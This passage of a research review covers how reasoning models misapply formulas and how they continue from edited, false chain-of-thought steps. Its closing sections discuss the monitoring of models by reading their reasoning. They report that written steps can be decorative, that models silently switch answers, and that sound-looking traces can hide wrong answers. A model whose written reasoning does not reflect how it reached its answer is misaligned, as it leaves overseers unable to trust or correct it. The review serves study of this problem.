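The teacher's information may matter less when the student already has a workable method. In maths, *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that a teacher given an unrelated worked solution could be more useful than one given only the correct final answer. The two teachers also received different amounts of text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of correctness.

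Reinforcement learning and distillation succeeded on different mechanisms. The student's success rate before training predicted well what reinforcement learning would repair, while the teacher's accuracy with the formula predicted this no better than chance. For distillation, the teacher's accuracy was the better predictor. A developer can measure both before training and choose the method accordingly.

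There is little evidence that either remedy carries over to differently worded problems. On the 46 textbook problems, models trained with worked examples scored 19.0% and models trained similarly without them scored 15.2%, a difference that could be noise. The distilled models scored below 10%. However, the researchers had not matched these problems to the formulas they taught the models, so the scores are a weak test of transfer.

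### Better answers without better judgement

Training could also improve a model's answers without improving its judgement of when a formula applies. Ran and colleagues measured that judgement by taking the share of problems outside the formula's range that a model called invalid and subtracting the share of problems inside the range that it called invalid. On the mechanisms that the models learned by reinforcement learning, this difference fell by 9.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 15.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B.

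One possible reason is that the models learned to use the more general logarithmic formula on both sides of the limit. This formula also works for small increases, so a model that always uses it does not need to check the range. Accuracy inside the range never fell by more than 10 points on a learned mechanism, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

Conversely, Qwen3-8B became better at judging whether the standard formula applied without a similar gain in solving problems where it didn't. Adding a reward for judging validity correctly improved its judgement on new mechanisms by 25 points compared with rewarding answers alone, but its accuracy outside the formula's range on those mechanisms rose by at most 9 points under any reward.

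After reinforcement learning for correct answers, 74.5% of Qwen3-8B's remaining errors on its training mechanisms matched the standard formula, up from 29.8%. The share may have risen because training removed slips and faulty code, rather than because the model used the formula more often. When the wrong method is cleanly executed, the error may be harder for a user to spot, because the program runs and the result looks plausible.

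### What thinking mode changes

The table shows how much accuracy several models lose outside the formula's range, alongside their accuracy on the textbook problems. Qwen3.5-27B and the last two models answered all 46 textbook problems, and the other open models answered 38.

| Model | Loss outside range, thinking off | Thinking on | Textbook problems, thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
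| Qwen3-8B | 31 points | 53 points | 9% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 | 42% | 49% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 30 | 32 | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 | 13 | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29 | 22 | 67% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28 | not tested | 57% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12 | not tested | 78% | 99% |

Thinking mode narrowed the gap in four of the seven open models tested with and without it, and widened it in the other three. The gap can widen even when thinking improves accuracy outside the range. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 20 points on the altered textbook problems and by 27 on the originals.

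The scores of 97% and 99% place an important limit on the study's conclusions. With thinking mode on, frontier models were almost never misled by these textbook changes, and they far outperformed the small models that Ran and colleagues had trained. The researchers did not test frontier models with thinking on across the 72 mechanisms, so it is unclear whether those models would also close the gap there. The findings apply most directly to small models and to large models without thinking mode, which some users turn off for speed and lower cost.

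The error still occurs occasionally in newer frontier models. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists correct flawed questions and grading in six physics benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol then averaged between 79% and 95%, depending on the benchmark. One question it still missed was about a projectile that explodes in flight. In all four attempts, it applied a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to the places where they landed. That rule describes all the fragments at a single moment, but they may land at different times.

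## Edited reasoning: how models continue from a step they did not write

Researchers can edit a model's chain of thought like any other part of the prefix. They take one that ended in the right answer, change one step, delete everything after it and let the model continue. This edit is answer-preserving even if the changed step is false, because the question stays the same. Most forced detours on taxi routes are not answer-preserving.

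A false step can mislead a model. In most written reasoning, each step builds on the one before, so the common continuation of a false step relies on it. To avoid this, the model has to work from the question or the steps before the false one.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes an early version of the test, from 2023, in which Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into a chain of thought and had the model write the rest again. Two studies from 2026 made such edits on a large scale and got very different results.

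### Seven edits at five points

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models on problems from competition maths, science and logic. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and were all trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers split each chain of thought into steps at the blank lines and edited it at the step nearest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length.

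One of the maths problems asks for a two-digit number. Putting a 5 in front of it makes a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. If the number is N, then 500 + N = 9N − 12, so N is 64. The table shows what each edit did to one chain of thought for this problem.

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | The new number is 500 plus the original number |
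| Paraphrase | The whole chain so far, in different words |
| Random characters | Stray letters and symbols make up a third of the last step |
| Encyclopedia text | A passage on the US government's power to end slavery |
| Wrong step | 500 plus the original number is 12 less than nine times the original |
| False fact | Nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than that number with a 5 in front |
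| Unrelated reasoning | The start of a chain of thought on bias in machine learning |

After each edit, the same model wrote eight continuations. It counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight reached the right answer. In most settings, the models were robust on nearly every problem, whatever the edit. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, and early edits did more harm than late ones. By the time a chain is 90% complete, it often contains most of the solution, which may be why late edits did so little harm.

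Five out of eight is a lenient standard, because a model whose continuations each have an 80% chance of being right will meet it on 94% of problems. But the share of correct continuations was also high in a harder test, in which von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps into logic problems and let the model write a paragraph between insertions. The R1-Distill models in the table are smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

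| Model | Correct after one wrong step | Correct after five |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |

The researchers kept only problems that all nine models, including the weakest, had solved, so that they could attribute failures to the edits. This choice helped the models, so the results show how well they recover on problems comfortably within their ability.

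Some of the wrong steps may also have been harmless. Another language model wrote them, and the example in the table of edits is correct because it restates the condition in the problem, so a model has no error to recover from. This can't explain the overall result, though, because the models did about as well with false facts and irrelevant text.

### Doubt and the cost of recovery

The models' output often expressed doubt right after an edit. After the passage on slavery, one model wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that its problem was about a two-digit number, and returned to that problem.

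To measure doubt after an edit, von Recum and colleagues had a language model check whether each of the next 20 sentences suggested that something earlier was wrong or irrelevant. In unedited reasoning, 15% of sentences did. The share jumped after irrelevant or misleading edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in chains that ended in the right answer, which is weak evidence for the researchers' view that doubt helps recovery.

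A more direct test added the word "Wait" after the edit. On logic problems, this raised robustness by less than one percentage point after wrong steps, where there was little room for improvement. It raised robustness by 20.5 points after unrelated reasoning inserted 10% of the way through. Adding "Wait" therefore seems most useful when the reasoning has moved to another topic.

Recovery also made the reasoning longer. The table shows how the length changed compared with the original chain, leaving out the inserted text.

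| Edit | Median of the nine models | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +6% | +404% |
| Paraphrase | −37% | +331% |
| Random characters | +18% | +502% |
| Encyclopedia text | +158% | +665% |
| Wrong step | +16% | +390% |
| False fact | +20% | +392% |
| Unrelated reasoning | +35% | +441% |

An irrelevant passage lengthened the reasoning far more than a false step did. On average, encyclopedia text made the reasoning more than three times as long, but the smallest model and Phi-4-reasoning-plus account for much of that average. For the other seven models, the reasoning roughly doubled in length. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, so fixing errors can't be the main reason for its extra length.

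### Why would a paraphrase do harm?

Rewording the chain of thought lowered robustness more consistently than any other edit, even though it should be one of the safest because it keeps the content. A few of the paraphrases did lose some content. Von Recum and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare samples with the originals, and it rated 92% to 98% of them equivalent, depending on the subject.

The researchers think the main cause is the loss of expressed doubt. Rewording removed many hedges and second thoughts, leaving doubt in only 7% of sentences. The models continued in the same assured style, with doubt in 8% of sentences, and most finished sooner.

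This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Adding "Wait" after a paraphrase raised robustness by at most 3 points, although one word may not be enough to restore a habit. The paraphrase was also the only edit that changed the whole chain up to that point, so part of the harm may come from the amount of unfamiliar text.

Another experiment suggests that style matters. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, took the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model insert an error, and let the tested model finish. On school arithmetic, an early version of QwQ-32B answered 66.4% of problems correctly when the opening came from its own solution, but only 24.0% when it came from a different model's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.3% and 87.0%, so its accuracy hardly depended on which model had written the opening.

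QwQ-32B can sometimes continue from another model's reasoning. When von Recum and colleagues gave it edited chains from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, it was robust on 97.1% of problems, compared with 99.3% for its own chains. Both models were trained to reason at length, so their reasoning may have been similar enough in style for QwQ to continue as usual.

### Bypass, self-correction and propagation

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found much less recovery on difficult questions. In their example, someone has five apples and buys three more. The original step gives a total of 5 + 3 = 8, and the edited step says that she buys seven more, for a total of 12. A model can continue in three ways:

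- In silent bypass, it gives the answer 8 without mentioning the edited step.
- In self-correction, it points out that the problem says three, not seven, and then gives 8.
- In error propagation, it accepts the edited step and answers 12.

Their main model was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. They used questions that it had answered correctly in at least three steps, and edited one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through its reasoning.

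| Questions | Accuracy without edits | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Propagation also varied among the knowledge questions, which all have four options. It was 7.5% for high-school psychology, where the model was usually right, and 49.5% for abstract algebra, where it was right only 38% of the time. As in the other study, early edits did more harm. Across all the questions, propagation was 33.5% after early edits and 22.5% after late ones.

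The division between bypass and self-correction is unreliable because it depends on how the researchers worded the instructions to the language model that judged the responses. In one case, the edited step had "not true" evaluating to true, and Gemma calculated with the correct value without comment. The judge counted this as an implicit correction under the original instructions but as a bypass under stricter ones. Across four versions of the instructions, the share of bypasses among continuations without propagation ranged from 4% to 89%.

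Jia and Mu had two people label 500 continuations without seeing the judge's labels. The labellers agreed with each other on 97.4% of them, but they often chose "bypass" where the judge had chosen "self-correction", so silent bypass is probably more common than the table shows.

Propagation is easier to identify because it requires a wrong final answer, and the two people never disagreed about it. But the automatic scoring sometimes marked correct answers to the hard reasoning questions as wrong. Of 35 hard reasoning continuations it had labelled as propagation, the people relabelled 40% as bypass. In a random sample of 60 continuations, they found propagation in none of the arithmetic cases, 15% of the knowledge cases and 24% of the hard reasoning cases, which is the same order as in the automatic scoring but with a smaller gap.

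### Difficulty or type of edit

The three rows of that table differ in both difficulty and the type of edit. On school arithmetic the researchers changed numbers and operators, while on the other questions they inserted misleading statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. To separate the effects of difficulty and edit type, Jia and Mu tried both kinds of edit on an easy task and on a hard one, which used long arithmetic expressions from the hard reasoning set. The table shows how often the error propagated.

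| Edit | School arithmetic | Long arithmetic expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Propagation rose with difficulty for both kinds of edit, but far more when the edit changed the calculation, probably because the model goes on to calculate with the wrong number. On two other tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, numerical edits did slightly less harm than misleading statements. The size of the numerical error hardly mattered. On the long expressions, adding 1 to a number led to propagation in 68.1% of cases, compared with 64.5% for doubling it and adding 3.

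Jia and Mu also fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation the regression could explain, and the type of edit for only 0.8%, which seems to understate the effect of the type of edit. The hardest level contained only numerical edits, so the regression counted some of the 46-point gap between the edits on long expressions as difficulty. Treating all the hard reasoning tasks as one level still gives difficulty 97.1%, but only about one continuation in seven had a numerical edit, which limits how much variation the type of edit could explain. The table is the better guide, and it shows that both factors can have large effects.

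### Why the two studies differ

The logic problems in the first study come from the same benchmark as the hard reasoning questions in the second, so the tasks alone can't explain the disagreement. The next table shows how often errors propagated in each of Jia and Mu's three models.

| Model | School arithmetic | Knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
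| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Model size can't explain most of the disagreement between the two studies, although larger models generally recovered better in the first and all three models in the second are fairly small. Llama-3.1-8B gave wrong answers after 65.5% of edits to hard reasoning questions. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is the same size and has the same underlying model, answered 95.0% of the first study's logic problems correctly after a wrong step. The main difference between these models is that DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B to imitate long reasoning, with its frequent checks and second thoughts.

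R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only model in both studies, also recovered well in the second. That result is less clear, because Jia and Mu edited the numbered steps that the model writes after it finishes thinking. If the thinking stayed in the prefix, the model may have copied the right answer from it.

The selection of questions probably explains much of the rest. Jia and Mu kept any question that the tested model had answered correctly, including by luck. Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.8% on the four-option knowledge questions. If it picked at random on questions it couldn't otherwise answer, nearly half its correct answers were lucky, and almost any disturbance could have changed them. The same calculation for Gemma gives about 11%. Requiring nine models to solve each problem, as the first study did, removes most of this luck.

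Some of what Jia and Mu call propagation may therefore be ordinary failure. They found that wrong continuations reused more of the words introduced by the edit than bypasses did, but on hard reasoning the shares were only 1.7% and 0.8%. A useful control would be to cut the chain at the same place, leave the last step unedited and count how often the model still goes wrong.

The figure of 3.9% for school arithmetic, however, may be too low. Silver and colleagues tested the larger Gemma 2 27B on the same set of problems, and its accuracy fell from 90.8% to 12.1% after an error in its own opening. Jia and Mu's figure may be lower because more than three quarters of their edits to school arithmetic replaced an operator, such as a plus with a minus. If the original result stayed in place, as in "5 − 3 = 8", the model could continue with the right number. Propagation was 2.6% after these edits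 and 8.6% after changes to a number.

### Arithmetic and unit errors in newer models

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested 13 models, including several more recent ones, on school arithmetic. They gave each model edited partial solutions to finish, using 100 problems for each kind of edit. One kind made an equation false. Another changed the units but kept the statement true, for example by giving 240 minutes as 14,400 seconds when the question asked for hours.

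| Model | Correct equation | False equation | Original units | Changed units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% | 83% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% | 85% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% | 87% | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% | 97% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% | 99% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% | 100% | 98% |

Small models lost most of their accuracy after a false equation, while the larger ones lost little or none. The unit results are harder to interpret because many of the questions don't specify a unit. If a question asks "How long will it take?", an answer in seconds may be reasonable even when the answer key is in minutes.

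These models could also restart the solution, which is easier than continuing from the middle of a chain. When a partial solution gave 40 − 7 as 89, Gemini 3 Flash worked through the problem from the beginning, got 33 and described the 89 as a typo. Other edits had less effect. Leaving out steps lowered scores by 2 points on average, and a false claim about what the problem's author thought lowered them by 3.

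### When the whole opening is wrong

In the edits described so far, the model usually had some correct reasoning to return to. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, gave it none. They started the model's thinking with text of one of four kinds:

- empty rambling
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
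- a faulty solution to the right question

Accuracy fell after all four kinds of text, by up to 92% of its original value. When Yang and colleagues asked them directly, R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters usually identified the first three kinds as unhelpful. The large models almost always identified unrelated reasoning as unhelpful, yet they still tended to continue it when it appeared as their own thinking.

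Larger models sometimes did worse. When the opening was the first tenth of an unrelated chain of thought, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. The researchers read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failed responses, and 28 of them continued the unrelated topic. Self-questioning appeared in 29 of the 30, but only about details within that topic.

Expressing doubt helps a model recover only if it leads the model back to the question, which is easier when the prefix already contains some of the model's own work on the problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a faulty solution raised accuracy considerably, but only to about half its normal level.

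### Mistakes that models make themselves

An edited step is an imperfect substitute for a natural mistake. Researchers usually plant errors in problems that the model can solve, while natural mistakes are most common in problems that are hard for it. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that a small reasoning model's errors on competition maths often came early and spread through steps that each made sense given the previous one.

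Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, compared planted and natural errors. They put a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's thinking. In one case, the thinking ended with $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18. Three R1-Distill models reached a wrong answer in their thinking and then gave the correct one on 55% to 78% of school arithmetic problems, and openly corrected the error on fewer than 6%.

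The models rarely corrected their own mistakes in this way. Without planted errors, the 8-billion-parameter model's thinking reached a wrong answer on 17.5% of problems, and its final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases. A high rate of recovery from planted errors is therefore poor evidence that a model will correct its own.

Extended reasoning helps with natural errors, but much less than one might expect from the results on edited steps. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that when a judge found at least one failure in a response to a competition maths problem, thinking models still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models.

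Training models on flawed openings might help them recover from errors, but the evidence is weak. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 problems, each with a false first step. A model trained on such openings solved 24, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved 19, and the untrained model solved 20. Each score has a standard error of about four points, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

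### What ignoring a false step implies

A model that ignores a false step and still gives the right answer is reliable in one sense, but the result also shows that the written step did not determine the answer. This matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to check how the model reached its conclusion. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls a step decorative if it has little causal effect on the answer, and true thinking if the model follows it to reach the answer.

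One correct answer after an edit makes a step false does not prove that the model made no use of the original step. In the apple problem, the question itself gives the number three, so a model could use the written step when it is correct and the question when the two conflict. It may also have checked the false step and rejected it without writing this down. Researchers can test whether the model needed its written reasoning by cutting the chain short and prompting for an answer. According to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), Lanham and colleagues found that this often left the answer unchanged, especially in larger models.

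One continuation is also a small sample. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* for generating many continuations from the same partial chain, because any single chain is only one of many ways the model could have reasoned.

Bypass may also happen because the answer is familiar. In the cipher tests, GPT-4 often gave the right word after wrong steps because the word was likely, and a model might similarly remember the answer to a published arithmetic problem. Phan and colleagues checked this with newly made problems and still found silent recovery, so memory can't fully explain bypass.

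There is some evidence that models' internal states reflect errors that their output doesn't mention. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on these internal states. Given a correct chain of thought and a wrong one, the classifier distinguished them correctly about 95% of the time. The models rated their own confidence at 4.87 out of 5 for correct chains and 4.55 for wrong ones.

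Researchers disagree about whether this internal signal can help a model recover. Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal they found to correct errors. Jia and Mu could predict from internal states whether a model would follow a false step, but their strongest edit to those states changed the outcome in only 14 of 57 such cases. Phan and colleagues had more success by strengthening a direction they associate with criticism, which raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy after planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%. Weakening it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Their method may have worked because they planted the errors in easy problems that the model could already solve.

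Recovery also doesn't mean that a model has detected an edit to its reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models detected such changes with only modest accuracy, and were no better with their own reasoning than with another model's.

Jia and Mu see a dilemma for people who monitor models by reading their reasoning. On easy tasks the reasoning often doesn't determine the answer, so an error in it may be a false alarm. On hard tasks the reasoning does determine the answer, but the model has followed the error before anyone can intervene. The second point is weaker, because a reader who spots the error can often still reject the finished answer. Wrong answers whose written reasoning looks sound are a greater risk.

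That risk may grow on unfamiliar problems. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on artificial school maths problems in which a program can check every step. Correct answers and valid reasoning almost always went together on problems like those in training, but did so less often when problems needed more steps. Models trained on problems paired with the reasoning from unrelated ones still answered 82% of the familiar problems correctly, but never wrote a valid chain of thought.
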